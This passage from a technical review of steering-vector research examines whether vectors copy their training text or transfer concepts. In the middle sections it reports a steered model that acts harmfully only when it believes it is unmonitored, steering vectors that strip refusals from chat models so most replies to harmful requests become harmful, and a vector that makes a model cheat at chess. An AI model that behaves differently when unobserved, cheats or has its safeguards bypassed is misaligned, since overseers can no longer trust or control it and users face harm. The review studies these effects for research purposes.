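The first term stores the sentence to be rewritten, and the second should change its sentiment. With λ at 0.5 or 1, "the desserts were very bland" came back unchanged, and at 1.5 it became "the desserts were very tasty". From positive to negative, "the taste is excellent!" became repetitive text about bitter taste at 1.5 and "the taste is unpleasant" at 2.

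They used a classifier trained on Yelp reviews to check whether the output's sentiment had flipped, and BLEU-4 against the original sentence to measure how much of it remained. As they varied λ from 0.25 to 10, the trade-off between changing the sentiment and preserving the sentence was comparable to that of several systems built specifically for rewriting text, although methods borrowed from machine translation did much better on a different test set. Performance remained competitive with as few as 10 sentences per class.

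This is a real test of transfer, unlike the recovery scores, because the 200 sentences used to compute the difference did not include the test sentences. The test sentences could still share words with them, though. Restaurant reviews use a small set of adjectives, and "tasty" may well have appeared in the 100 positive sentences, but nobody checked. Some flips also lost the subject, as when "it was delicious!" became "it was a very bad night". A sentiment classifier would count that as a success, and only the BLEU score would reflect the loss.

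Separate averages can't show how many sentences both changed sentiment and kept their content, as with the useless system that Krishna and colleagues describe. The printed examples show that some sentences did both, but counting them would require combining the two scores for each sentence.

A second test, on 19 other rewriting tasks, is harder to interpret. Subramani and colleagues used λ = 0.25 and measured single-word overlap with a reference rewrite. They got 0.774 for emphasising an adjective and 0.819 for moving a phrase from the front of a sentence to the back, well above a fine-tuned GPT-2 (0.263 and 0.398). But in the printed Yelp examples, the sentence often stayed the same even at twice that strength. Moving a phrase hardly changes which words a sentence contains, so a system that returned its input would score very well. They don't report a score for the unchanged input, which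 would have shown whether the difference vectors had any effect.

In *Harnessing the Latent Space*, Subramani (2026) looks back on these experiments and distinguishes "exact steering" from "concept-based steering". Under his 2022 definition, a vector is a steering vector for a sentence only if it makes the model generate exactly that sentence. He notes that the term now mostly refers to vectors that push towards a concept. He also writes that a single direction can flip sentiment "reliably". This overstates the original results, in which the output was repetitive at high strengths and steering worked less well from positive to negative than the reverse. He is more cautious about the LSTM work, in which vectors could store random sequences of up to 28 tokens almost perfectly. He says this did not guarantee that the vectors would be useful for anything else.

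### Vectors trained on one example

Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), in *One-Shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-Relevant Behaviors in LLMs*, also trained each vector on a single example, but they tested it on new inputs. They were interested in cases where a researcher can't collect contrast pairs, for instance because a deceptive model misbehaves only on inputs that nobody has found yet. For a prompt x, they used three objectives:

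- promotion: find the v that makes a chosen reply y⁺ as probable as possible, i.e. maximise P(y⁺ | x; v)
- suppression: find the v that makes an unwanted reply y⁻ as improbable as possible, i.e. minimise P(y⁻ | x; v)
- mixed: do both at once

Promotion uses the objective of Subramani and colleagues with a prompt added, so it carries the same risk that the model will recite the training text. Suppression gives the model no text to recite, but the model can satisfy the objective by avoiding the exact words of y⁻ while continuing the behaviour in other words.

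In one case study, Dunefsky and Cohan used a model from Poser, a set of role-play scenarios with fine-tuned models. The model chooses a harmful action only if the prompt implies that nobody is monitoring it. They trained each vector on a single monitored prompt. Adding the best vector switched the model to the harmful action on 93.4% of the monitored test prompts, and subtracting it switched the model to the harmless action on 83.4% of the unmonitored ones. Reversing the signs changed far fewer answers (1.1% on the monitored prompts and 15.9% on the unmonitored ones).

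The model could only answer A or B here, so it could not have copied a sentence. It could have copied a letter, but if the harmful action is A about as often as B, a vector that only promotes one letter would flip at most about half of the answers. The result is good evidence of transfer to new scenarios, although it comes from the best of several vectors.

They trained 24 vectors to stop Gemma-2-2B-it, a small chat model, from refusing harmful requests, 12 by promotion and 12 by suppression. They tested the vectors on HarmBench, a collection of such requests, and used a classifier to decide whether each reply was harmful. The best vector succeeded on 96.9% of the requests, but only three of the 24 exceeded 70%, so the choice of training example evidently matters a great deal.

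For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Dunefsky and Cohan trained one vector on one request to promote the words "Here's a step-by-step guide". After they adjusted it based on replies to a few validation requests, 93.1% of the steered replies on the test set were harmful. The closest this experiment comes to a check for copying is a run in which they left the model unsteered and started every reply with "Here's a step-by-step", so the model had in effect already recited most of the target. Only 30.0% of those replies were harmful. If the vector only produced its target phrase, it should have scored about the same.

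That comparison rules out the simplest copying explanation for the success rate. It doesn't show how often the steered replies contained the phrase, so the vector may have both stored the phrase and weakened refusal. Counting the replies that contain the phrase, and reporting the success rate for those that don't, would separate the two effects.

**Retracted falsehoods.** The third case study shows that a vector can suppress a phrase without removing the behaviour that the phrase accompanies. If a researcher starts Gemma's reply with a false statement, such as that Albert Einstein is best known as a musician, the model tends to continue with "Just kidding!" and then give the right answer. Dunefsky and Cohan tried to remove this behaviour with vectors. The steered replies no longer contained strings like "Just kidding!", but the model still switched to the truth, without warning. A difference-of-means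 vector had the same effect.

Counting the phrase would have indicated complete success, although the model kept correcting itself. The researchers looked for another explanation and measured how improbable each kind of reply was under the base model, Gemma before chat training. Replies that maintained the falsehood were by far the most improbable, and those that switched abruptly to the truth were much closer to normal text. The researchers take this to mean that the switch is less abnormal than it seems to a human reader. That may well be true, but it concerns how plausible the text is. The vectors still removed the wording more completely than the behaviour.

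Vectors trained on different examples pointed in very different directions, even in the refusal experiments. Either many directions have the same effect, or a large part of each vector is specific to its example. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) uses the mixed objective with models that describe images. It adds a term to stabilize the search because one example may not be enough to reach a good solution in a limited number of steps.

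### A vector trained on 48,000 examples

At the other extreme, *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) trained a single vector on 48,000 examples of an arbitrary calculation. The paper is mainly about subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model's output even though that output is unrelated to the trait. It tests whether a steering vector could produce the same abilities.

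The calculation came from a small neural network with random weights, which turns four whole numbers between −50 and 50 into four others. Since the weights are random, the language model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) can't have seen the rule before. The researchers added the vector at layer 14, at the last token of the prompt only, and trained it to make the correct answers likely. They chose the settings on 2,000 further examples and tested on 3,000 new ones. They then changed the test inputs, either by adding 0.5 to every number and recomputing the answers or by writing the original numbers as English words.

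The table gives the average error, where lower is better, and R², the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − Σ(ŷ − y)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the correct answer, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average correct answer. Always predicting the training average gives an R² of 0.

| Source of the answers | New whole numbers | Numbers plus 0.5 | Numbers in words |
|---|---|---|---|
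| Training average | 5.46 / 0.00 | 5.45 / 0.00 | 5.46 / 0.00 |
| Linear formula | 4.48 / 0.27 | 4.48 / 0.27 | 4.48 / 0.27 |
| Steering vector | 3.54 / 0.39 | 4.45 / 0.11 | 5.30 / −0.13 |
| Student | 3.73 / 0.38 | 4.14 / 0.29 | 4.47 / 0.16 |
| Teacher | 1.05 / 0.92 | 2.41 / 0.70 | 3.24 / 0.49 |

The test used new whole numbers, so the vector's result can't come from stored answers. The vector is also too small to store the training answers. It consists of 2,048 numbers, or about 33,000 bits at 16-bit precision, while the 192,000 numbers in those answers would need several hundred thousand bits even at a few bits each. To do better than a linear formula, the vector must have captured some regularity in the calculation.

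That regularity depended on the form of the training inputs. When the numbers were written as words, the vector had a lower R² than a constant answer, although the calculation was the same. The teacher, which the researchers had fine-tuned on 50,000 examples, also lost about half of its R², so changing the format is hard for any model trained on digits alone. But the student matched the vector's score on ordinary inputs and kept much more of that score on the altered ones. The half-number result is less clear-cut than R² suggests, because the vector's average error still matches the linear formula's, and a few large misses can lower R², which squares the errors.

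They found a similar limit when they trained a vector to make the model count letters in a list of words. The vector raised accuracy from 27.3% to 48.8% on counts from 0 to 10, the range in the training data. On counts from 11 to 15, the model with the vector got nothing right, while the best student reached 11.1%. The 48.8% may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the vector's settings using the same examples they report results on. Neither task involves writing about a concept, so these experiments test how narrowly a vector fits its training data, not whether it copies phrases.

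### What separates storage from transfer

Of the conditions that might determine whether a steering vector copies its training text or transfers a concept, only the test inputs have been tested in isolation. Dubiński and colleagues kept the vector and the calculation fixed and changed only how the inputs looked, and R² fell from 0.39 to −0.13. If the test used only new whole numbers, the vector would look as good as the student. The recovery experiments are the limiting case because they use no new inputs.

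The effect of the number of examples is harder to assess because the studies, which used from one to 48,000, also differed in their models and tasks. With enough examples, a vector can't store all the text. If each reply is around 100 tokens long, the 72 replies per concept in AxBench might total 7,000 tokens, several times what a single input vector could hold in Llama-3.1-8B. A vector could still store a few phrases that recur in many of the replies, which would help most with the training objective. Transfer also doesn't require many examples, as the refusal vectors show.

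The variety of training examples may matter more than how many there are, since a vector trained on 48,000 examples in one format did not generalize to another. Nobody has tested this directly. Replacing some of the 48,000 examples with ones that spell out the numbers would test it.

Maximising the probability of a target text produced both the vectors that make a model recite a sentence and the Llama vector that led to harmful replies to new requests, so this objective alone doesn't determine whether a vector stores its training text. The length of the target could matter, because a recited sentence specifies the whole output, while "Here's a step-by-step guide" leaves everything after it to the model. Dunefsky and Cohan tried promotion and suppression on the same refusal task, but we can't tell from HarmBench success rates which leads to more copying.

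In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues optimised a vector without target texts, using a reward for cheating at chess against a computer opponent. The steered model won 90.6% of its games, and it could win only by cheating. The vector had no target wording to store, though they trained and tested it in the same chess environment.

Research on concept steering is missing a simple experiment. A researcher could train vectors on 1, 10 and 72 wedding texts with the same objective, steer the model on new prompts, and report both the concept score and the longest run of words each reply shares with any training text.

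## Testing on concepts left out of training

If a method has stored phrases from its training replies, those phrases help only on the concepts they came from. An evaluator can therefore leave some concepts out of training and check how much lower the method scores on them.

A vector fitted to a single concept can't be tested on concepts left out of training, because fitting it requires examples of the concept it steers towards. HyperSteer, the network that Sun and colleagues trained to turn descriptions into steering vectors, can be tested this way because it learns one rule for all concepts, which the evaluator can apply to a new description. Prompting can be tested this way too, because it requires only a description of the concept.

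### How AxBench builds its concepts

All the held-out tests below take their test concepts from AxBench, whose concepts come from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers call these directions features. An automatic pipeline then has a language model write a short text label for each one. Wu and colleagues turned these labels into a benchmark as follows:

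1. They copied up to 16,000 labels per SAE from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists SAE features. GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4o-mini had written most of them.
2. GPT-4o-mini assigned each concept to a genre: text, code or maths.
3. For the positive examples, they drew instructions from a pool in the same genre, and GPT-4o-mini answered each one while working in the concept. The pools came from a general instruction collection, a set of Python tasks and a set of school maths problems.
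4. For the negative examples, they drew 70% of the instructions from text, 15% from code and 15% from maths, and used the same examples for every concept.
5. To test whether a method can recognise a concept, they added hard negatives. These are texts that use a word associated with the concept in another sense, as a text about a boxing ring would for weddings.
6. To test steering, they drew ten AlpacaEval instructions per concept, whatever its genre.

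The hard negatives check whether a detector responds to a word or to its meaning. The steering test has no counterpart to them.

Concept500 consists of four sets of 500 concepts, one for each combination of model and layer. Each set has 36,216 training examples, which is consistent with 72 positive examples per concept plus 216 shared negatives. Concept16K has 15,582 concepts for Gemma-2-2B and 16,000 for Gemma-2-9B. It provides only training data, and its replies are at most 64 tokens long.

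Many of the labels describe particular words. Examples from Wu and colleagues include "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts" and "References to rental services and associated equipment". A reply that uses "root" in a mathematical sense expresses the first concept and also repeats a word from its description. No test can separate concept expression from lexical reproduction for such labels, because expressing the concept means using certain words. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels lean towards single tokens and miss more abstract ideas. A benchmark made from these labels rewards copying more than one made from concepts like nostalgia, which a writer can convey without any particular word.

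The genres also don't match between training and testing. In Concept500, 21 to 28% of the concepts are about code and 7 to 9% about maths, depending on the set. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training replies for a code concept in answer to programming tasks, but the steering test might ask for an explanation of natural selection. If a vector for C++ syntax scores badly, it may have stored snippets that don't fit the new question, or the question may have no sensible answer that contains C++. The difference of means for a code concept may also largely point towards code in general, since all its positive examples answer programming tasks and most of its negative ones don't. Separate scores for each genre would show how much this matters, and a comparison of held-in with held-out concepts needs the same mix of genres in both groups.

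### What the description can supply

Leaving a concept out of training removes its example replies from the seed data but keeps its description. Suppose the description is "references to weddings and bridal clothing" and the user asks how to unblock a drain. The steered model could give ordinary advice about drains and mention weddings and bridal clothing somewhere in the middle. Every word about the concept would then come from the description in the seed data, even though the method never trained on that concept.

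A deliberately useless baseline, like the one Krishna and colleagues built for style transfer, would measure how high a score copying the description can get. The evaluator would append "This also relates to" and the description to the unsteered model's answer. The result should still get 2 for instruction and perhaps 2 for fluency. The AxBench rubric gives a concept rating of 1 when the concept appears only minimally or awkwardly, so the overall score would be 1.5. The average AxBench scores in the held-out tests below are all much lower.

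Real methods can do more than copy words from the description. Wu and colleagues have a model that predicts a concept's vector from its description, and they looked at which output tokens two of the predicted vectors favour. For a description about business terms, entrepreneurship and financial aspects, the ten most favoured tokens included "investment", "asset", "portfolio" and "investor", and only "financial" also occurred in the description. The other description was the Chinese title of the *Tao Te Ching*, and all ten tokens were forms of "ethical" or "moral", English words that the model can't have copied from the description. The vector seems to represent the wrong concept, though, since the first two characters of the title also form the ordinary Chinese word for morality. Two examples are too few to generalise from, and the tokens a vector favours may differ from what a model writes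 when steered with it.

They also measured how much steering suffers when only a description is available. They trained the predicting model without the Concept500 concepts and compared its vectors with ones trained on each concept's own examples:

| Vectors | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B | Recognition, 2B | Recognition, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the concept's examples | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.965 | 0.966 |
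| Predicted from its description | 0.415 | 0.466 | 0.945 | 0.965 |

The steering columns give the AxBench score (0 to 2), and the recognition columns use the scale on which 0.5 is chance. Both rows cover the same concepts, so differences in difficulty can't explain why steering fell by 18% on the smaller model and 26% on the larger one. Recognition hardly changed, so a vector can evidently identify a concept nearly as well and still be a good deal worse at making the model write about it.

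### HyperSteer and the corrected gap

Sun and colleagues tested held-in and held-out concepts with two different sets of 500, and one of the sets might simply be easier than the other. Prompting gives a way to correct for that, because it involves no training on either set. If prompting does better on the held-out concepts, they are probably easier, and a steering method should do better on them too. The corrected gap is

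G = (Mᵢₙ − Mₒᵤₜ) − (Pᵢₙ − Pₒᵤₜ)

where M is the steering method's score and P is the score for prompting. For HyperSteer on Gemma-2-2B, this gives (0.742 − 0.608) − (0.731 − 0.762) = 0.134 + 0.031 = 0.165. On Gemma-2-9B, it is (1.091 − 0.934) − (1.075 − 1.091) = 0.157 + 0.016 = 0.173. The correction is small on both models, so most of the drop isn't due to difficulty as prompting measures it.

These figures are for the best version of HyperSteer, which reads the steered model's activations on the user's prompt. Sun and colleagues also tested two simpler versions:

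| Method | 2B held-in | 2B held-out | 2B corrected gap | 9B held-in | 9B held-out | 9B corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | | 1.075 | 1.091 | |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.170 | 0.751 | 0.633 | 0.134 |
| HyperSteer, description and prompt text | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.098 | 0.842 | 0.760 | 0.098 |
| HyperSteer, description and activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 0.165 | 1.091 | 0.934 | 0.173 |

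Copying could account for more or less of HyperSteer's score than the corrected gap. On the 2B model, the gap is 0.165 and the score is 0.742, but part of the gap could have causes other than stored phrases, and stored phrases could also contribute to the rest of the score.

Copying is not the only cause of the gap. A network trained on 72 replies about rental services has learned what people rent and what they complain about, and a user would want it to use this knowledge in new sentences. It has also learned how GPT-4o-mini interprets vague labels, such as "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", which helps on this test because GPT-4o-mini is also the judge.

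The gap also doesn't reflect some kinds of copying. HyperSteer receives the concept description for both training and held-out concepts, so repeating words from it raises both scores and cancels out. Stock phrases that GPT-4o-mini used across many concepts also cancel out, because the network can reuse them for a new concept.

The correction assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the same concepts are difficult for both prompting and steering. If one set contained more code concepts, for example, steering performance might drop much more than prompting performance.

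A method can have a small gap between its held-in and held-out scores because it learned little about its training concepts. When Sun and colleagues started HyperSteer's network from random weights, it scored 0.601 held-in and 0.582 held-out, a gap of only 0.019. Starting from a copy of Gemma's weights widened the gap to 0.110 but raised both scores, to 0.733 and 0.623. This experiment used only ten concepts, so the exact values are unreliable.

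### FLAS and a gap close to zero

The gap almost disappears with a newer method, flow-based activation steering (FLAS), which Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, trained on Concept16K. FLAS moves the activation in several small steps instead of adding one vector:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) · v(hₖ, kT/N, c)

Here c is the description, N is the number of steps (three by default) and T controls the strength. At each step, a network computes the direction v from the current activation, so the path can bend, and activations at different token positions can move in different directions. Jin and colleagues trained the network to make the target replies likely and penalized it when different concepts produced similar movements.

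On Gemma-2-2B, FLAS scored 1.025 on held-in concepts and 1.015 on held-out ones. On Gemma-2-9B, it scored 1.185 and 1.113. The raw gaps were 0.010 and 0.072, compared with 0.134 and 0.157 for HyperSteer.

Jin and colleagues used 100 concepts per set and report a 95% confidence interval of 0.968 to 1.060 for the held-out score on the smaller model, so a gap of 0.010 is indistinguishable from zero. If scores vary about as much between concepts in HyperSteer, an average over 500 concepts should be accurate to about ±0.02, and a corrected gap, which combines four such averages, to about ±0.04. HyperSteer's gaps of 0.165 and 0.173 are much larger than that.

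The FLAS gaps can't be corrected for difficulty because the prompting scores were measured on different concepts. The earlier list of held-out concepts wasn't public, so Jin and colleagues drew their own, but they took the prompting scores from the earlier papers. This also weakens the claim that FLAS beats prompting on new concepts. Its lead of 0.253 on the 2B model is far too large to come from the choice of concepts, but I wouldn't rely on its lead of 0.022 on the 9B model.

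A gap near zero suggests that FLAS doesn't depend much on phrases it stored for particular concepts. But the gap would also be near zero if FLAS relied on words from the description, which it receives for both held-in and held-out concepts. This is a real possibility, because at every step FLAS uses an encoding of the description from a frozen copy of the steered model's first two layers. After only two layers, the encoding is presumably still close to the individual words. When Jin and colleagues removed FLAS's access to this encoding, the held-out score fell from 1.015 to 0.109. A drop was expected, since FLAS has no other information about which concept to express, and it doesn't show whether FLAS relies on the description's meaning or its wording.

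HyperSteer and FLAS both improved on held-out concepts as the number of training concepts grew. HyperSteer's score rose by roughly the same amount each time Sun and colleagues multiplied the number of concepts by a fixed factor. FLAS began to score higher than prompting somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts and was still improving at 16,000. Training on more concepts may help a method learn a more general rule, but it also makes the training set more likely to contain a near-synonym of each test concept. These results don't separate the two effects.

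### A model trained to accept steering

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept 100 AxBench concepts out of every stage of training. Their model, Mancelle-3B, learned to follow steering signals during pretraining. It has 844 units, each a group of related SAE features, and a separate encoder signals to the text-writing layers which units should be active or inactive in the next stretch of text.

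To steer with a description, the researchers use a model that represents sentences as vectors to compare it with the units' descriptions, and then apply a small learned correction. Mancelle-3B receives the description only as 844 numbers, so the model can't copy words from it as FLAS could. The later training data also discourage copying, because the replies, written by GPT-4.1-mini, had to convey a concept from the first sentence onward without ever naming or describing it.

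The table shows part of their evaluation without adversarial attacks. Each rating runs from 0 to 2.

| Model and method | Uses examples of the test concept | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, description with correction | No | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Mancelle-3B, description without correction | No | 1.10 | 1.74 | 0.83 |
| Mancelle-3B, signal computed from examples | Yes | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
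| Qwen2.5-3B, prompting | No | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| Pythia-2.8B, prompting | No | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia-2.8B, prompting after extra training | No | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |

With the steering strength at zero, Mancelle-3B gets a concept score of 0.28, so a description of an unfamiliar concept has an effect. Examples of the concept add another 0.17. These figures aren't comparable with the HyperSteer and FLAS scores, because Castillo and colleagues used a different judge (GPT-5.6 Luna) and the table gives separate ratings instead of the AxBench score.

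The learned correction made the signal from a description much more similar to the one computed from examples (cosine similarity rose from 0.03 to 0.41), but it raised the concept score only from 1.10 to 1.14. Most of the effect therefore comes from matching the description to units that the model could already use. Castillo and colleagues chose those units to cover as much of the pretraining text as possible, so many of the test concepts probably have a unit close to them, and their subjects can appear in training even when their labels are left out.

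The highest concept score came from Pythia with extra training on the same GPT-4.1-mini replies and the concept in its prompt. Copying is easiest in this setup because the prompt states the concept in words, but Pythia was also trained on replies that avoid naming the concept. Counting how often its replies repeat the prompt's wording would show which of these matters more.

### Building a sound split

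The table uses six concepts to show how a held-out test can go wrong. D, E and F are real AxBench labels. A, B and C are invented, as are all the words on the right.

| | Label | Family | Words in its training replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Terms related to weddings | Ceremonies | bride, vows, flowers |
| B | References to brides and grooms | Ceremonies | bride, groom, speeches |
| C | Mentions of funerals | Ceremonies | grave, hymn, flowers |
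| D | Error messages related to system calls and file operations | Software faults | error, path, denied |
| E | Terms related to programming errors and error handling | Software faults | error, exception, retry |
| F | References to rental services and associated equipment | Commerce | deposit, van, marquee |

An evaluator should keep only one concept from each group of near-synonyms before choosing test concepts. A and B mean nearly the same thing, and so do D and E, so the evaluator could keep A, C, D and F. With all six concepts kept, a random choice of two test concepts would leave a near-synonym of at least one of them in the training set for 12 of the 15 possible pairs (all except A and B, D and E, and C and F). With A in the test and B in training, for example, a method could answer a test on weddings with phrases it stored for brides and grooms. Comparing labels by sentence embedding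 finds most groups of near-synonyms, and comparing the training replies can catch some that the label comparison misses.

Concept16K contains labels with similar meanings, so a held-out concept can closely resemble a training concept. For example, Wu and colleagues print five labels about error messages from a single cluster. Jin and colleagues chose their held-out concepts by random permutation, without regard to meaning. Sun and colleagues define held-out concepts as descriptions the network hasn't seen, which allows near-synonyms of training descriptions. Castillo and colleagues removed near-identical labels and labels that name a surface form from the concepts used for their GPT-4.1-mini replies, leaving 14,917. This filters the training list, but a sound test also requires comparing the training labels with the test labels.

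Weddings and funerals aren't synonyms, but both involve guests, flowers and speeches. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the method can reuse what it learned from the first. Splitting concepts by family, so that all ceremonies are held out together, prevents this. It also makes the test harder, so it would be useful to report separate scores for new concepts in familiar families and for entirely new families.

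A lookup baseline shows whether the split is strict enough. For each test concept, the evaluator steers with the vector of the most similar training concept. If a closely related concept is in training, the lookup would do well without generalising. When whole families of related concepts are held out, the nearest training concept to weddings might be rentals, and the lookup should fail. Barely beating the lookup is weak evidence that a method generalises.

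Training data can contain words associated with a held-out concept. Even when all ceremonies are held out, for example, the training replies about rentals mention a marquee. If a steered reply about a wedding also mentions one, the word could come from F, so the evaluator shouldn't count it as evidence of transfer. Words from the test description shouldn't count either. Nearly every common word will occur somewhere in Concept16K's more than one million training examples, so the check for shared vocabulary has to focus on the training concepts closest to the test concept and on phrases of several words.

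**Test concepts should be excluded from every stage.** Wu and colleagues also learned a mapping that converts vectors for one Gemma model into vectors for the other. They fitted it without the Concept500 concepts, and the converted vectors scored 0.444 on the 2B model and 0.541 on the 9B model, close to the 0.509 and 0.630 of vectors trained directly on each model. But the vectors they converted came from examples of the test concepts, and the seed data still contained all the training replies for those concepts. When steering by description, Castillo and colleagues avoided this problem by training the learned correction on other concepts.

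**Tune on other concepts.** With the remaining four concepts, the evaluator could train on D, choose the steering strength on F, and test on A and C. Suppose the scores are as follows:

| Strength | F | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

F does best at strength 2, where its scores on the test concepts average 0.55. If the evaluator instead picks the best strength for each test concept, the average rises to 0.75. The extra 0.20 comes entirely from tuning on the test set.

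AxBench tunes the steering strength on each test concept, although it scores the result on other instructions. Wu and colleagues also chose their training settings on ten concepts that overlap with Concept500. The ratings for Mancelle-3B come from whichever strength gave the highest concept score on the test concepts. That was the maximum strength for every version, so the choice probably made little difference. For other methods, the same rule can pick useless settings. For example, the difference of means reached a concept score of 1.11 on Pythia, but its fluency was 0.03.

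Jin and colleagues used T = 2 for every concept, which avoids tuning for individual concepts. However, they compared variants of FLAS on the same 100 held-out concepts that they report results on. They evidently didn't choose their default just because it scored highest, since steering at layer 10 scored 1.044 and they report 1.015 for their default, layer 20. Setting aside a few hundred of the 16,000 concepts for such comparisons would remove the doubt about whether selection inflated the reported score.

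## Testing under new wording, tasks and languages

If a steering vector depends on the words, answer labels or format of its seed data, its effect should weaken when those change. An evaluator can test for this by keeping the concept and changing the setting, for example by asking for free text instead of a letter, or asking in Korean instead of English. Unlike a test on held-out concepts, this test also works for a vector fitted to a single concept.

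A weaker effect doesn't prove that the vector was copying. The model may write Korean less well than English, and the judge may be less accurate in Korean. The steering strength may suit only the prompts the researcher tuned it on. The unsteered model may also already express the concept on the new prompts, leaving less room for improvement. An unchanged effect doesn't prove transfer either, since a fixed vector may promote the same seed words after any prompt. The most useful tests are those where copying and transfer would produce different words, not just different scores.

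### Vectors that encode the answer label

Multiple-choice contrast pairs keep most vocabulary out of a vector, but the vector can still encode the answer token. If the harmful option is A in most of the pairs, the average difference will point partly towards the letter A.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that a vector's effect varied a great deal from one question to the next. For some concepts, biases such as a preference for one answer token accounted for a substantial part of that variation. The vectors often kept their effect when the prompts changed, but for several concepts even reasonable changes made steering fail. An average over many questions would hide both problems.

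Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, examined a case where the answer label and the intended improvement coincide almost perfectly. A model reads a premise and a hypothesis and has to answer "entailment" if the hypothesis follows, or "contradiction" if it can't be true. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, answered "entailment" practically every time:

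| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is a friend of Bob. | Bob is a friend of Alice. | Entailment | 99.7% |
| Alice is taller than Bob. Bob is taller than Charlie. | Alice is taller than Charlie. | Entailment | 100% |
| Alice is married to Bob. | Alice is married to Alice. | Contradiction | 0% |
| Alice is next to Bob. Bob is next to Charlie. | Alice is next to Charlie. | Contradiction | 0% |

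(The last label is dubious. Three people at a small round table are all next to each other, so the premise leaves the question open.)

To repair this, they took 100 contradiction questions that the model got right with the help of worked examples, and 100 that it got wrong. The vector is the difference between the two sets' average activations at layer 13 of 16. Both sets contain the same kind of question, but the model answered "contradiction" every time in the first set and "entailment" every time in the second, so the vector may also reflect the difference between those answers.

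A simplified calculation shows the consequence. Suppose the activation contains a part r when the model has reasoned correctly, plus a part c or e depending on whether it is about to write "contradiction" or "entailment". Then

v = (r + c) − e = r + (c − e)

The vector contains the difference between the labels whether or not r exists. Yuan and Vlachos call this the label-outcome confound.

Applying the vector only to contradiction questions raised accuracy to 100%. But a vector that just forced the model to output the word "contradiction" would score as well on these questions, so this result doesn't show whether the vector improved the model's ability to recognize contradictions.

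### Testing on questions the model already gets right

The cross-rule transfer test checks whether a steering vector repairs the model's reasoning or forces a label, by applying the same vector to related questions with the opposite answer. The evaluator picks kinds of question on which the unsteered model is at least 95% accurate, steers the model on all of them, and counts how many answers change to the label that the vector was meant to promote. Many such changes would suggest that the vector forces the label, because a repair of the model's reasoning should leave correct answers unchanged.

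The unsteered model got 498 of 500 entailment questions right (99.6%). The steered model got 202 right (40.4%) and answered "contradiction" to the other 298. Five different samples of 500 questions gave almost the same result. A vector computed by principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, reduced accuracy to 44.2%. The researchers repeated the test on MNLI, a standard collection of more natural sentence pairs, and accuracy on questions the model had handled well fell to 35.4%.

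The results on three other reasoning tests, with 100 questions each, are even more telling:

| Test | Unsteered | Steered | Fixed bonus for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUTRR (family relations) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SpartQA (spatial relations) | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| ProntoQA (chains of deduction) | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

In each row, the first two numbers add up to 1 because the model went from always answering "entailment" to always answering "contradiction". On CLUTRR, every answer changed but the accuracy stayed the same. The last column, which matches steering exactly, comes from leaving the activations alone and adding a constant to the label's score just before the model picks a token.

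Yuan and Vlachos also varied which tokens they steered. The model writes its reasoning before the label. Steering only at the label gave the full improvement on contradiction questions, while steering only during the reasoning gave none. Together, these results are strong evidence that the vector acts on the answer word.

The same mechanism can make steering look successful. Qwen-3.5-9B-Instruct tended to answer "contradiction" too often, and its vector pointed towards "entailment". Steering raised its accuracy on entailment questions from 45.2% to 74.2%. The researchers rightly don't count this as a pass, since the model was far below the 95% threshold before steering.

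A third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B, seldom answered in the required format. Steering raised its accuracy on CLUTRR from 0 to 100%, and Yuan and Vlachos conclude that the vector forced the model to write a correctly formatted label that happened to be right. Format must explain a lot of this gain. But the two labels are equally common in their version of CLUTRR, so forcing the same label every time would give only 50% accuracy. The steered answers included both labels, so something besides the forced format must have determined which one the model wrote.

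Yuan and Vlachos are also inconsistent about steering strength. The main experiment used α = 1.5. They write that no strength restored contradiction answers without damaging entailment answers, but their table shows 100% accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1 when every question is steered. The table may cover only contradiction questions at those strengths, but that can't be the whole explanation, because its unsteered accuracy of 69.6% is for the full mix of questions. If the table is right, the same vector might have passed the test at a lower strength, and the finding that steering forces a label would apply only to strong steering.

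### Removing the label from the vector

Yuan and Vlachos propose three remedies but test none of them. One is to balance the labels within the correct and the wrong answers. In the notation above, the correct answers would then average r + (c + e)/2 and the wrong ones (c + e)/2, so subtracting the second average from the first would leave only r.

Balancing the entailment data requires questions that the model gets wrong, and Llama got only about 30 of 11,427 wrong. The researchers would have to induce more mistakes, perhaps with misleading worked examples, but the vector might then contain traces of those examples instead. Balancing is much easier for ordinary multiple-choice data, where researchers can swap the answer letters.

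Their second proposal is to swap the labels in the templates, so that the contrast depends on the logical relation rather than on a particular answer word. The third is to remove the label tokens' direction from the vector, which also applies to any other seed word.

They also recommend easy checks for any steering study with a fixed set of answers, such as plotting how often the model gives each answer before and after steering, and comparing the vector with a fixed bonus for the answer token. If the vector and the bonus perform equally well, there is no reason to think the vector does more than make that token more likely.

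### Vectors from English, French and multiple-choice prompts

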